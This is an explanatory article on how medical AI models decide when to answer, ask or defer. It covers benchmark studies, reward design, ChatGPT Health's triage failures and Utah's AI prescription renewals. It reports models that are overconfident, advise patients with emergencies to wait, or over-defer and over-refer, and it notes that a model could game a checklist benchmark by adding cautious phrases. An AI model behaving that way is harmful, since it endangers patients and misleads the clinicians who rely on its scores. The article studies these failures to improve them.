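*Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs* (Handler, Bedi and Shah, 2026) tests five leading models for premature closure, the medical term for settling on a conclusion before there is enough information. When the correct answer was removed from the options, the models still chose a wrong one for 55% to 81% of 500 American exam questions and 53% to 82% of 490 questions from AfriMed-QA, a collection of African medical questions.

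A model that has learned from exams can reasonably choose the closest option, because exam questions almost always include a correct answer. Patients do not come with a list of possible diagnoses, so Handler and colleagues also tested models on questions without options. The models gave inappropriate answers to an average of 30% of 861 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical conversations, and to 78% of 191 questions that physicians had written to provoke mistakes. Instructions that emphasised safety reduced these errors but did not eliminate them.

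### Three models with the same evidence

A model might abstain because more information might settle the question, or because the case might need a clinician. Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, tested whether models distinguish between these two situations. They used 50 invented patients from a public dataset, showing each patient to the models with 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the recorded evidence, for a total of 200 test states. The models were Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra.

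For each state, the test went as follows:

1. The model saw the patient's age, sex and some answers about symptoms and history, with a list of possible diagnoses. It did not know how much evidence remained hidden.
2. It chose to decide, ask or defer. If it decided, it gave a diagnosis, and if it deferred, the case went to a clinician.
3. If it asked, it then saw the hidden questions without their answers, chose one and received the answer from the patient's record.
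4. It then had to decide or defer, with no second question.

At least two of the models chose different actions in 137 of the 200 states. Even with the full record, they disagreed on 37 of 50 patients. Gemini made a diagnosis for 92% of patients once it had three quarters of the evidence. Qwen asked for more evidence in 80% of cases when it had a quarter of it, and in 50% when it had all of it and there was nothing left to reveal. With all the evidence, Gemini asked for more in 6% of cases and GPT in 2%.

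Qwen's behaviour is understandable because it had no information that the record was complete. Similarly, a doctor who has finished a questionnaire may still want a blood test. But a system built on Qwen would need a rule for requests that nobody can answer, or half of the patients with complete records would be left waiting.

The evidence that Qwen's questions led to better diagnoses is weak. In the 105 states where Qwen asked a question while some evidence was still hidden, Yang and Wu compared giving it the answer to that question with giving it the answer to one picked at random. Qwen then made a diagnosis 67.6% of the time after its own question and 57.1% after a random one, a difference that may be due to chance. Its diagnoses were right about equally often, at 64.8% and 66.7%. The extra information seems to have made Qwen more likely to answer without making its answers more reliable.

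The dataset gives each patient's diagnosis but not the best action at each stage, so the study can't show which model behaved most sensibly. The instructions also told the models that this was a benchmark and not patient care, which may have made them more likely to guess. GPT was run with reasoning switched off.

### Stated confidence on brain scans

The tests so far withhold information about patients but don't change the kind of patient. *Answer or Defer?* (Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the problem of unfamiliar patients by testing the same models on two populations. Eight freely available models that accept images classified 3,888 single slices from brain MRI scans by whether they showed a tumour or other gross abnormality, and gave a confidence from 0 to 100 for each. Of these slices, 1,206 came from patients treated for glioma, a type of brain tumour,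 and 2,682 from healthy volunteers.

The researchers looked for a confidence threshold that would keep errors among accepted answers under a chosen limit. They picked each threshold after seeing the results, so the figures below are the best each model could have achieved on the glioma patients.

| Model | Slices accepted with at most 5% errors | With at most 10% | With at most 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
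| Gemma-4-12B | 0% | 24.4% | 48.3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0% | 0% | 57.8% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 0% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| MedGemma-4B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

None of the eight models could meet the 5% limit for even a small share of slices. MedGemma-4B, which Google adapted for medicine, missed more than half of the slices with a lesion, while its stated confidence averaged 95%. Confidence also hardly changed with lesion size. Qwen3.6-27B detected the largest lesions nearly twice as often as the smallest, but its confidence rose only from 95% to 96%.

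The models' confidence mostly reflected which answer they had given. Gemma-4-12B was about 97% confident when it answered "yes", whether or not there was a lesion, and about 90% confident when it answered "no". Sabbaghziarani and colleagues show how this can make confidence look useful in one population and harmful in another. If confidence depends only on the answer, its covariance with correctness is:

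q(1 − q) × (confidence in "yes" − confidence in "no") × (share of "yes" answers that are right − share of "no" answers that are right)

Here q is the share of "yes" answers, and a positive result means higher confidence goes with right answers. Among glioma patients, 83% of Gemma's "yes" answers were right, and its overall results imply that about 44% of its "no" answers were. The last bracket is therefore positive, and the formula gives about +0.006. Among healthy volunteers, every "yes" is wrong and every "no" is right, so the last bracket becomes −1 and the formula gives about −0.016, which means Gemma was most confident when it was wrong. The direction of the link changed between the two populations for all eight models, though for some models the link was close to zero in one population.

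Choosing a threshold on the wrong population could be dangerous. Two models met the researchers' error limits on healthy volunteers without deferring anything, because they rarely reported a tumour. In glioma patients, one of these models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, detected only 4% of the slices with lesions.

The study is a limited guide to current systems. Its models are fairly small, and the correct answers come from outlines drawn on whole scans, so some lesions may not have been visible on the slice a model saw. The patients' and volunteers' images also differ in ways unrelated to disease. For example, software had removed the skull from the patients' images but not from the volunteers'. To check the effect of disease frequency separately, the team recalculated results for the glioma patients with different shares of abnormal slices. When that share fell from 70% to 10%, the proportion of Gemma's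 "yes" answers that were wrong rose from 17% to 81%.

The table sorts these tests by what the researchers changed.

| Test | What changed | Unfamiliar patients? |
|---|---|---|
| Machcha and colleagues | Removed key facts or added an option to abstain | No, only missing information |
| Cocchieri and colleagues | Removed the correct answer and sometimes the question | No, only missing information or options |
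| Handler and colleagues | Removed the correct answer, or asked open questions that called for caution | Not by design |
| Yang and Wu | Revealed 25% to 100% of the evidence | No, only missing information |
| Socrates and colleagues | Nothing; used real records from one hospital | Not by design |
| Sabbaghziarani and colleagues | Compared glioma patients with healthy volunteers | The closest test, though none of the models has a defined validated population |

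A model could do well on every test of missing information and still fail on the infant's X-ray, where nothing is missing from the image.

### How HealthBench scores a hedge

HealthBench approaches hedging through written checklists. Physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for its conversations, each worth up to 10 points or carrying a penalty for harmful advice, according to TechRound. Another language model, GPT-4.1, checks the reply against the list. One of the things it marks under accuracy is whether the reply acknowledges uncertainty. The score for a conversation is:

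score = points earned, after penalties ÷ maximum possible points

Hedging is one of HealthBench's themes. In an example from *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025), a user demands a final answer on what is causing a headache and refuses to say anything more. DR. INFO, the AI medical assistant being tested, replied that it could not make a diagnosis from so little information, named several possible causes and recommended seeing a health professional.

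Suppose, as an invented example, that a reply about a headache earns 5 points for saying that the information is insufficient, 3 for listing warning signs and 2 for recommending a check-up, and loses 6 for naming one cause as certain. A reply that earns all the points and loses none scores 10 ÷ 10, or 1. A reply that lists the warning signs and recommends a check-up but declares the headache a migraine scores (3 + 2 − 6) ÷ 10, or −0.1. If the penalty were only 2, the same reply would score 0.3. How strongly the benchmark discourages false certainty therefore depends on the penalties physicians chose, and a reply can make up for poor hedging with points elsewhere.

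This method can show whether a hedge suits the conversation, which a percentage can't. It doesn't show whether the model hedges more on questions it would get wrong. A model could learn to add the right cautious phrases to answers about headaches without getting any better at recognising a patient it has little information about.

In April 2026, OpenAI released a successor, HealthBench Professional, based on the kind of conversations clinicians have with chatbots. At least three physicians reviewed each example, according to OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that GPT-5.4 outperformed doctors who had unlimited time and internet access. A high average score on such tasks does not show whether a model defers the right cases.

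### The reward that makes deferring worthwhile

Ordinary exam scoring gives a model no reason to abstain. If a right answer earns 1 point while a wrong answer and an abstention both earn 0, guessing costs nothing, and a model trained to maximise its score should always answer. Developers can change this with a penalty. Let a right answer earn +1, a wrong answer −L and a deferral 0. If the model's chance of being right is p, the expected reward for answering is:

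p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−L) = p(1 + L) − L

Deferring earns 0, so answering is better only when p(1 + L) is greater than L:

answer if p > L ÷ (1 + L)

| Penalty for a wrong answer (L) | Answer only if the chance of being right exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 80% |
| 9 | 90% |
| 19 | 95% |

This is Chow's rule with the cost of a deferral set at 1 ÷ (1 + L).

Developers don't have to give the model this formula. In reinforcement learning, the model tries responses on many practice cases and shifts towards those that are rewarded more. If its answers to one kind of case keep losing points, it learns to defer on cases of that kind. But it can learn this only from the patients in the practice cases.

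Suppose a hospital then uses a model trained with L = 9 on infants who were not in the training data. The model is 97% confident about each of them but right for only 60%. Since 97% is above the 90% threshold, it answers. From its own confidence, the expected reward is 0.97 − 0.03 × 9 = +0.7. The true expected reward is:

0.60 × 1 + 0.40 × (−9) = 0.6 − 3.6 = −3

Deferring would have scored 0. Raising the penalty, L, is a poor solution because L would have to exceed 32 to push the confidence threshold above 97%, and the model would then also defer every familiar patient about whom it was less than 97% confident.

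Stating the penalty in the instructions doesn't work reliably either. Promptfoo, which tests AI systems for weaknesses, summarises research in which models from several companies ignored such trade-offs when choosing whether to answer. Promptfoo recommends that ordinary software read the model's stated confidence and apply the threshold. The rule would then be applied consistently, but it would still depend on the stated confidence. On the glioma patients' scans, no threshold could keep errors among the accepted answers to 5% for any model.

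### Training a model to recognise its own errors

One training method, refusal-aware fine-tuning, teaches a model to decline the kinds of questions it gets wrong. Ge, Cortez and Alemzadeh (2026), in *DoC*, test a version called R-Tuning, which works roughly as follows:

1. The developers ask the model many questions with known answers.
2. They separate the questions it answered correctly from those it got wrong.
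3. They train it further to answer the questions it got right and to decline those it got wrong.

Training examples have to match what the model being trained can answer. Allahyar, White and colleagues (2026), in *GLiDE*, trained a general decision model partly by having it imitate other models. For the answer "I don't know", they instead used the confidence of the model they were training, because another model's uncertainty does not show what this one can answer.

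Other developers use separate parts of a model to answer and to check the answer. ASPIRE, a method Ge's team also tested, adds two small sets of trainable weights to a language model. One is trained to make the diagnosis and the other to estimate how likely that diagnosis is to be correct. The system answers only if the estimate is high enough.

Tang and Chen's OmniMed-Jev goes further by making the decision without generated text. The developer supplies a list of possible answers, and an added "decision head" uses the model's internal representation of each one to assign it a probability. The researchers compared this with a version of the same model that wrote its answers as text, using the same images and a similar amount of training. The decision head reduced calibration error by up to a factor of ten. Accuracy was similar except when counting cells, where the text version did better.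 Tang and Chen caution that the decision head also received more detailed training signals for each image, which may explain part of the gain. For diagnoses where only one answer can be right, the probabilities add up to 100% even if that answer isn't listed, so the list needs an entry for "something else".

Developers can also reward the confidence figure itself. In one simple scheme, the model states a confidence c and loses points according to how far it was from the outcome:

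penalty = (1 − c)² if the answer is right, and c² if it is wrong

If a model states confidence c and its true chance of being right is p, the average penalty is p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c², which is lowest when c equals p. A model that is right 60% of the time has an average penalty of 0.24 if it states 60% and 0.38 if it states 97%. A reward for accuracy alone would not penalise the higher figure. The model has to learn the 60% from practice cases, however, so this method, like the others, corrects overconfidence only on patients similar to those in training.

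### Deciding when to commit during a consultation

A model listening to a conversation has to choose when to name a diagnosis, because one named too early may be wrong and one named too late is no use to the clinician. Ge and colleagues' system, DoC ("Defer or Commit"), listens to a conversation led by a clinician and either names a diagnosis or waits for more evidence. "Defer" here means to wait, since the patient is already in a clinician's care.

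The training data give each conversation's diagnosis but not the moment when it became clear, so the researchers estimate that moment:

1. They train a model to name the diagnosis from complete conversations.
2. They run it on longer and longer openings of each conversation, with eight attempts at each length.
3. They mark the earliest point from which at least 75% of attempts are right at every later stage. They ignore the opening exchanges, where a correct diagnosis is probably a guess.
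4. They retrain the model on the parts after these points and repeat the process as long as accuracy does not fall and the points move earlier.
5. They train the final model to output "defer" before the marked point and the diagnosis after it, then refine it with reinforcement learning.

The last step rewards a correct first diagnosis with +1 and penalises a wrong one with −4.5. Never committing costs −1.5, so waiting forever is not a free option. With these figures alone, committing is better than never committing when:

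p − 4.5(1 − p) > −1.5, which gives p > 3 ÷ 5.5, or about 55%

If never committing to a diagnosis carried no penalty, the threshold would be 4.5 ÷ 5.5, or about 82%. Even a modest penalty therefore leads the model to answer at much lower confidence. In practice, rewards for timing and for keeping to a correct diagnosis also shift the threshold.

The team tested the methods on transcripts of 60 simulated emergency calls and on 69 conversations from exams in medical history-taking. The table shows how often the first diagnosis was right, counting a failure to commit to one as wrong.

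| Method | Emergency simulations | History-taking exams |
|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 70.0% | 47.8% |
| ASPIRE | 71.1% | 40.1% |
| DoC | 76.7% | 51.2% |
| GPT-6 Sol, instructions only | 75.0% | 48.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, instructions only | 82.8% | 53.6% |

DoC, R-Tuning and ASPIRE all used the same very small model, so DoC's lead over the other two is mostly due to training. DoC performed nearly as well as much larger commercial models, though those ran with their reasoning switched off. In the emergency simulations, DoC committed 22% of the way through on average.

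A clinician certified as an emergency medical technician rated DoC's suggestions as helpful in 35 of the 60 simulations, neutral in five and harmful in 20. One in three is a high rate of harm for a system designed to wait until it is confident. The clinician's most common complaint was wrong predictions. The ratings come from one person, who already knew the correct diagnoses.

### Training on hospitals and diseases the model has not seen

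Developers might reduce a model's overconfidence on unfamiliar patients by including some of them when teaching it to defer. They could leave one hospital, age group or disease out of the diagnostic training, then add those patients to the practice cases for reinforcement learning. Suppose they add 100 infants and the model is right about 60. With L = 9, answering all of them earns 60 − 360 = −300 points and deferring earns 0, so the model would learn to defer when a record shows a patient that young. Repeating this with many groups might teach it to be more cautious in general about patients unlike those it learned to diagnose.

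The main uncertainty is whether the model learns general caution or only a list of exceptions. A model that has learned to defer on infants may still answer confidently about a pregnant woman. Developers can check by keeping another patient group out of both stages of training and measuring how often the model defers on those patients.

The evidence is encouraging but indirect. Fisch and colleagues trained a selection rule for lung cancer scans on simulated changes in the mix of hospitals. It did better than confidence alone at an outside hospital, but the simulated changes were mild. GLiDE, trained on more than 500 families of tasks, came first in a public ranking that includes hidden questions from fields absent from the public benchmarks. Its overall calibration error was 2.0%, which suggests that broad training can help confidence stay calibrated on new material. However, the ranking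 is not a medical test, and a new field of questions differs from a new kind of patient.

Six of the 69 history-taking conversations in DoC's tests have, by accident, a diagnosis that never appeared in training. A model that has never learned a disease should probably keep waiting, as the safest course. But the accuracy measure counts waiting to the end as an error, and the reward deducts 1.5 points for it. Developers who want a model to hold back on unfamiliar diseases would need to include such patients in training and give full credit for never committing to a diagnosis for them.

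### Deferring too often

A model can also become too cautious. Yang and Wu gave Qwen the same 200 states but let it only decide or abstain, and compared the results with those from the version that could also ask.

| With two options | Number | What changed when Qwen could also ask |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 105 | 43 were lost |
| Wrong diagnoses | 32 | 14 became correct diagnoses or deferrals |
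| Abstentions | 63 | 15 became correct diagnoses |

Overall, Qwen made 27 fewer correct diagnoses and only two fewer wrong ones, leaving 29 more cases without a diagnosis. The change is therefore worthwhile only if a wrong diagnosis is at least as bad as about 15 unresolved cases. The figures also imply that Qwen made seven fewer errors with complete records, where it often requested information that did not exist, and five more with incomplete ones. Asking one question seems to have led it to give some wrong diagnoses in cases where it would otherwise have given none.

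Training or instructions that encourage questions can overshoot in a similar way. Managed Healthcare Executive reports that a framework called BODHI raised one model's rate of clarifying questions from under 8% to 97%. That is a large improvement if nearly every test case lacked something important. In a clinic where most cases are straightforward, a model that asked questions in 97% of them would waste time, and people would learn to ignore its questions.

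Developers can test for both failures by requiring a diagnosis even when a model defers. Ge's team did this, counting a deferral as correct only if the forced diagnosis was wrong and a commitment as correct only if the diagnosis was right. By this measure, DoC made the right choice 79.3% of the time in the emergency simulations and 61.8% in the history-taking exams. The measure slightly favours committing, because it counts a deferral as an error even when the forced diagnosis was right only by luck. To use it, developers also need patients with known diagnoses, including some from outside the population the model was trained on.

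## ChatGPT Health and the failure to send patients to emergency care

Most of the systems described so far pass a difficult case to a clinician, but a consumer chatbot talks to the patient directly, so when a problem is serious it can only tell the patient to get help. On 7 January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for health questions. Two days later, researchers at Mount Sinai in New York began testing whether it told people with emergencies to go to hospital. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reports that it under-triaged 52% of the emergencies, advising less urgent care than the patients needed.

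### Sixty cases in sixteen versions

The team wrote 30 scenarios from 21 areas of medicine. Each had two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood tests, for a total of 60 short written cases, or vignettes. The researchers then varied the patient's race and sex, whether the patient had trouble getting care, and whether a friend or relative had offered an opinion such as "it's nothing serious". The 16 variations of each vignette produced 960 responses, each from a new conversation.

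ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency for each vignette. Three physicians had independently judged which levels were correct using clinical guidelines, and they agreed closely. They accepted one level for half the vignettes and two neighbouring levels for the rest. The table covers the vignettes with one correct level.

| Correct advice | Vignettes | Responses | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
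| Monitor at home | 8 | 128 | 35.2% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93.0% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 76.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 4 | 64 | 48.4% |

In 65% of its responses to patients who could have stayed at home, ChatGPT Health advised more urgent care than necessary (over-triage). Most of these patients were told to book an appointment, and none were told to go to an emergency department. Adding test results reduced over-triage from 95% to 34%.

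The four emergency vignettes described either an asthma attack or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood when the body lacks insulin. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 missed emergencies. In a supplementary test on stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the body's main artery, all 128 responses recommended emergency care. Adding these to the original 64 responses would lower the under-triage rate from 52% to 17%, so the higher rate applies to two difficult conditions, not to emergencies in general.

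Girish Nadkarni, the study's senior author, told OPB that the problems arose when there was an "element of time" (*ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*, 2026). A patient with asthma or ketoacidosis may look stable when describing their symptoms but get much worse within hours.

An outside opinion made ChatGPT Health more likely to change its advice in cases where the physicians had accepted two levels of urgency. The advice shifted in 13.3% of responses with such an opinion and 3.3% without one. Only 21 of the 40 shifts were towards less urgent care. Race and sex had no significant effect, but the study was too small to rule out an important effect.

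### Naming the danger and still advising the patient to wait

ChatGPT Health's written explanations often mentioned the danger. In one asthma case, it described a raised carbon dioxide level as "an early sign you're not ventilating well". It then noted that the patient was "still speaking in full sentences" and recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. For ketoacidosis, it named the condition correctly but called it early or mild.

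Reassuring test results may have contributed to the missed cases of ketoacidosis. All five came from the version with laboratory results, and in one explanation ChatGPT Health called the patient's normal potassium and creatinine levels "reassuring". None of the 16 responses to the version with symptoms alone missed the emergency.

Researchers can examine the internal calculations of openly available models instead of relying on their written explanations, which may not show how they reached an answer. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) did this with Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model from Alibaba, on 400 cases that included 144 hazards. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal values ranked a hazardous case above a harmless one 98% of the time, but the model's own replies flagged only 65 of the hazards, or 45%. The two percentages measure different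 things and can't be subtracted, but they show that the model held useful information that often failed to affect its advice. The most successful attempt to correct this by altering the internal values fixed 19 of the 79 missed hazards but caused the model to miss four of the 65 it had previously caught.

*Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in three small models given the Mount Sinai cases. Signs of an emergency were clear in the models' internal values while they processed the case, but weaker when they chose a multiple-choice letter.

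Developers therefore need to test whether a model identifies warning signs separately from whether it gives the right advice. A model that misses a warning sign may need better medical knowledge. If it identifies the sign but still advises the patient to wait, it needs a better rule for choosing advice based on risk, and a test that scores only its explanation would not catch the error.

### Crisis alerts that disappeared

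ChatGPT Health also has a safeguard for suicidal users, a "Help is available" banner that links to a US crisis line. Ramaswamy's team tested it on 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts, and the banner appeared for only four.

One vignette described a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when the vignette included only symptoms, but in none of the 16 when it also included normal blood tests, even though blood tests don't show whether someone is in danger of suicide. ChatGPT Health recommended care within 24 to 48 hours for both versions, which the physicians considered acceptable.

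Ramaswamy and colleagues describe the alerts as inverted, appearing less often in more clinically severe cases. The banner appeared in one of the six vignettes in which the patient had identified a method, and in three of the other eight. That difference is too small to establish that the pattern was reversed, but the result for the 27-year-old shows that the safeguard was unreliable.

### Confidence and unfamiliar patients

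The study did not measure how much any case differed from the model's training data. The prompt asked for a confidence rating, but the paper does not analyse the ratings. Asthma and diabetes are common, and a general language model has almost certainly encountered them many times in training. The results therefore concern less obvious presentations of familiar diseases and bear only indirectly on patients unlike those in the training data. The researchers suggest that very mild and very urgent cases may be under-represented in training data. They did not test this explanation, and the model's perfect score on textbook emergencies shows that urgency alone did not cause the errors.

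*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) examined the chatbots' confidence as well as their triage, using messages based on 112 written cases. The chatbots missed 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%) and rated their confidence as high in all 23, so a rule that deferred cases with lower ratings would have caught none of them. They gave a high rating in 95.6% of all responses. The explanations often mentioned a severe decline but justified a delay because the patient was not actively suicidal or violent.

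### OpenAI's reply and the dispute over the test format

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". In a fuller reply in Medical Economics, the company said ChatGPT Health is built for conversations in which patients can answer follow-up questions. The Mount Sinai prompt instructed it to choose a level even if it would normally ask for more information.

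*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the format mattered. The team gave the 60 vignettes to six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, using only the basic variation, in which the patient was a white man with no trouble getting care and no outside opinion was included. They could not test ChatGPT Health itself because it was not available in their region. The table shows how many responses under-triaged each emergency. For the last two columns, the team rewrote the cases in a patient's style. Two AI judges scored the free-text replies, and a range means the judges disagreed.

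| Emergency | ChatGPT Health, original prompt | Newer models, original prompt | Newer models, free text | Newer models, one letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma, symptoms only | 15 of 16 | 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Asthma, with findings | 13 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 4–5 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 0 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 6–9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, with findings | 5 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
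| Overall | 52% | 17% | 50% | 21% |

The models' under-triage rate on the same patient-style messages was 50% when they replied in free text and 21% when they had to give a letter. Many free-text replies told the patient to be seen that day, and to go to the emergency department under certain conditions, such as a high glucose reading. The four-level scale has no option for "today", so the judges scored this advice as "within 24–48 hours". A physician who reviewed a sample of the replies thought that level was appropriate for two of these cases, and doubted that the asthma patient clearly needed emergency care.

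The answer format can also have the opposite effect. In an earlier experiment with a different asthma case, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in only four of 25 responses when it had to choose a letter, but in all 25 when it could write freely. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

These results make the 52% figure a weaker estimate of what happens in real conversations, but the format does not explain every error. With the original prompt, the newer models sent the asthma patient with test findings to the emergency department in all 12 responses, while ChatGPT Health did so in 3 of 16. ChatGPT Health also got the basic variation of that case wrong, and that variation is the fairest comparison.

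A real conversation would not necessarily produce better advice either. UCSF CODEX's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* describes another study in which a language model's accuracy dropped sharply when real people supplied the information. Some left out details or misunderstood the reply. Follow-up questions could recover missing details, but only if the model asks the right ones and the patient can answer them. A fair test would let the model ask questions and give it scripted answers, as Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend.

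### Results from later models

In July 2026, researchers in China put 150 respiratory questions to three newer chatbots through their public websites. Physicians scored the free-text replies without knowing which model had written them (Xiao, Liao and colleagues, 2026, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*). The table covers the 50 questions that called for immediate emergency care.

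| Model | Recognised all essential warning signs | Under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 88% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78% | 16% |
| Grok 4.1 | 68% | 22% |

This study's questions differ from Mount Sinai's, so the fall from 52% to 8% does not measure OpenAI's progress. But this study also used a single message with no follow-up, which suggests that a one-message test need not produce a high rate of missed emergencies.

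OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that physicians found fewer missed warning signs or referrals in replies from GPT-5.5 Instant than in replies from older models or other physicians. OpenAI ran this evaluation itself and gives no separate figure for emergencies. On 23 July it began offering the health features to adults across the United States. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) says that more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT health questions every week.

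### Nobody receives the case unless the patient acts

When a hospital system defers to a clinician, it can check that someone has accepted the case and page someone else if not. When a chatbot advises a patient to seek emergency care, the hospital has no record of the advice to follow up. The patient has to understand the advice, believe it and get to the hospital. Someone with ketoacidosis may be too confused to do any of this.

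As an invented example, suppose 100 people with emergencies consult a chatbot. It gives 92 of them the right advice, and 75% of those people follow it, so 69 reach hospital because of the advice. If the chatbot gave all 100 the right advice, 75 would reach hospital. If its accuracy stayed the same but 90% of people followed correct advice, about 83 would.

Conditional advice such as "Go now if your glucose is high" works only if the patient has a glucose meter and uses it. Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that 60% of the free-text replies made more urgent care depend on information the model did not have. Such a reply is a reasonable way to begin a conversation, but a patient may stop reading there.

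A service can reduce this dependence by bringing in a clinician. In *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, the online symptom checker of Britain's NHS 111 service missed one of five emergencies, a sudden rise in eye pressure that can cause blindness. But it recommended a call with a nurse, who could have corrected the mistake. ChatGPT and Gemini told this patient to go to the emergency department, but if they had wrongly advised waiting, no nurse would have been involved.

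### Missed emergencies and needless visits

A chatbot that sent everyone to hospital would miss no emergencies. The example below shows how many unnecessary hospital visits this would cause among 1,000 invented users, 60 of whom have an emergency. Physicians identified hazards in the same share of real patient messages in Basu's sample (12 of 200), though not every hazard required emergency care.

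| Chatbot's setting | Emergencies missed | Needless emergency visits |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: sends 80% of emergencies and 5% of other users | 12 | 47 |
| Cautious: sends 95% of emergencies and 20% of other users | 3 | 188 |
| Sends everyone | 0 | 940 |

Moving from the standard to the cautious setting catches nine more emergencies but leads to 141 additional needless visits, or about 16 for each emergency caught. Sending everyone catches the last three emergencies but adds about another 250 needless visits for each. These visits take patients' time and money, and they can delay care for others in a crowded emergency department.

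The threshold for advising emergency care can be calculated in the same way as the sepsis alert's. If one missed emergency is as bad as 50 needless visits, the chatbot should recommend emergency care when the probability of an emergency is above about 2% (1 ÷ 51). One of ChatGPT Health's explanations for the asthma case was that the findings "don't prove immediate respiratory failure", but proof is far too high a standard under this rule. When the physicians accepted either emergency care or a visit within 24 to 48 hours, ChatGPT Health chose the later visit 73% of the time.

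In the psychiatric test, the chatbots tended to err in the opposite direction. Of the 786 mistakes that Weilnhammer and colleagues recorded, 97% were recommendations for care that was too urgent, and the chatbots were right on only about a fifth of the cases that needed an assessment within a week. They missed few emergencies, but they also made many unnecessary or overly urgent referrals.

The right setting also depends on how common emergencies are among users, as with the endoscopy model. If only six of the 1,000 users had an emergency, the cautious setting would cause about 166 needless visits for each extra emergency caught. If a missed emergency is as bad as 50 needless visits, the cautious setting would be worthwhile for the first group but not for this one. A quarter of the psychiatric cases and a third of the respiratory questions were emergencies, probably far more than in ordinary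 use, so a setting chosen on such a test would send more people to hospital needlessly than expected from the test.

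## Utah's AI prescription renewals and how deferral is audited

Since January 2026, an AI system in Utah has been allowed to act on its own conclusions by renewing prescriptions and sending them to pharmacies, whereas a chatbot that tells someone to go to hospital leaves the decision with that person. Doctronic, the company that runs the system, charges patients $4 per renewal, according to Medical Economics (2026). If the system does not renew a prescription, it passes the request to a physician. Utah has published its contract with the company and some early results, so outsiders can examine how well the system selects requests to pass on.

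Utah law normally reserves prescribing for licensed professionals, but the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend such rules for one company for a limited time. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms for Doctronic. The parties signed it in October 2025, despite the word "draft" in its title.

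### What the system can renew and when it calls a physician

The system can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed the drug. It can't start a new drug or change a dose. The list of permitted drugs has about 190 entries, including common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes, depression and asthma. It excludes controlled substances and, according to company co-founder Matt Pavelle in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, all injectable drugs.

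Under the agreement, a request goes through five steps:

1. The patient opens an account and proves their identity.
2. The patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose and checks that the name matches.
3. The software searches Surescripts, a national pharmacy database, for a more recent prescription.
4. A chatbot asks what the drug is for, whether it is working and whether it has side effects. It also asks about other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and any blood tests the drug requires.
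5. The system applies clinical guidelines and either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or refers the patient to a physician licensed in Utah.

Some referral triggers are fixed rules. If Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose, a physician gets the case however confident the system is. Other triggers require the system to recognise a problem, such as conflicting information, a possible complication or complexity above "predetermined safety thresholds". The agreement gives no values for these thresholds. Patients can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists can see which renewals came from an AI system and can refer any of them back to a Doctronic physician.

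If the software can't read the label or match the patient's name, it gives the patient an email address for technical support instead of referring them to a physician. The system therefore abstains without deferring, and the patient may run out of medicine unless they think to ask for a doctor.

Doctronic's evidence before the launch came from patients unlike those renewing prescriptions. Its proposal cites a study of 500 urgent-care video consultations, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that the founders concluded from these data that the system could renew prescriptions safely. But people seek urgent care for a new complaint. Renewing a long-term treatment depends on whether anything has changed since the last prescription, which the study did not test.

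### Three phases of review

The agreement reduces physicians' involvement in stages.

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before the pharmacy receives it |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month, and escalated cases every quarter |

Published accounts of these phases differ. Medical Economics describes the first phase as 250 renewals in each class of drug, and Fierce Healthcare describes the second as a 10% sample. The agreement lets the Office's director amend the plan in writing, which might explain the differences. Whether the first phase is counted by drug class or by patient matters a lot for safety. The drug list has at least nine classes, so counting by class would require physicians to check at least 2,250 renewals in advance, instead of the renewals for 250 patients.

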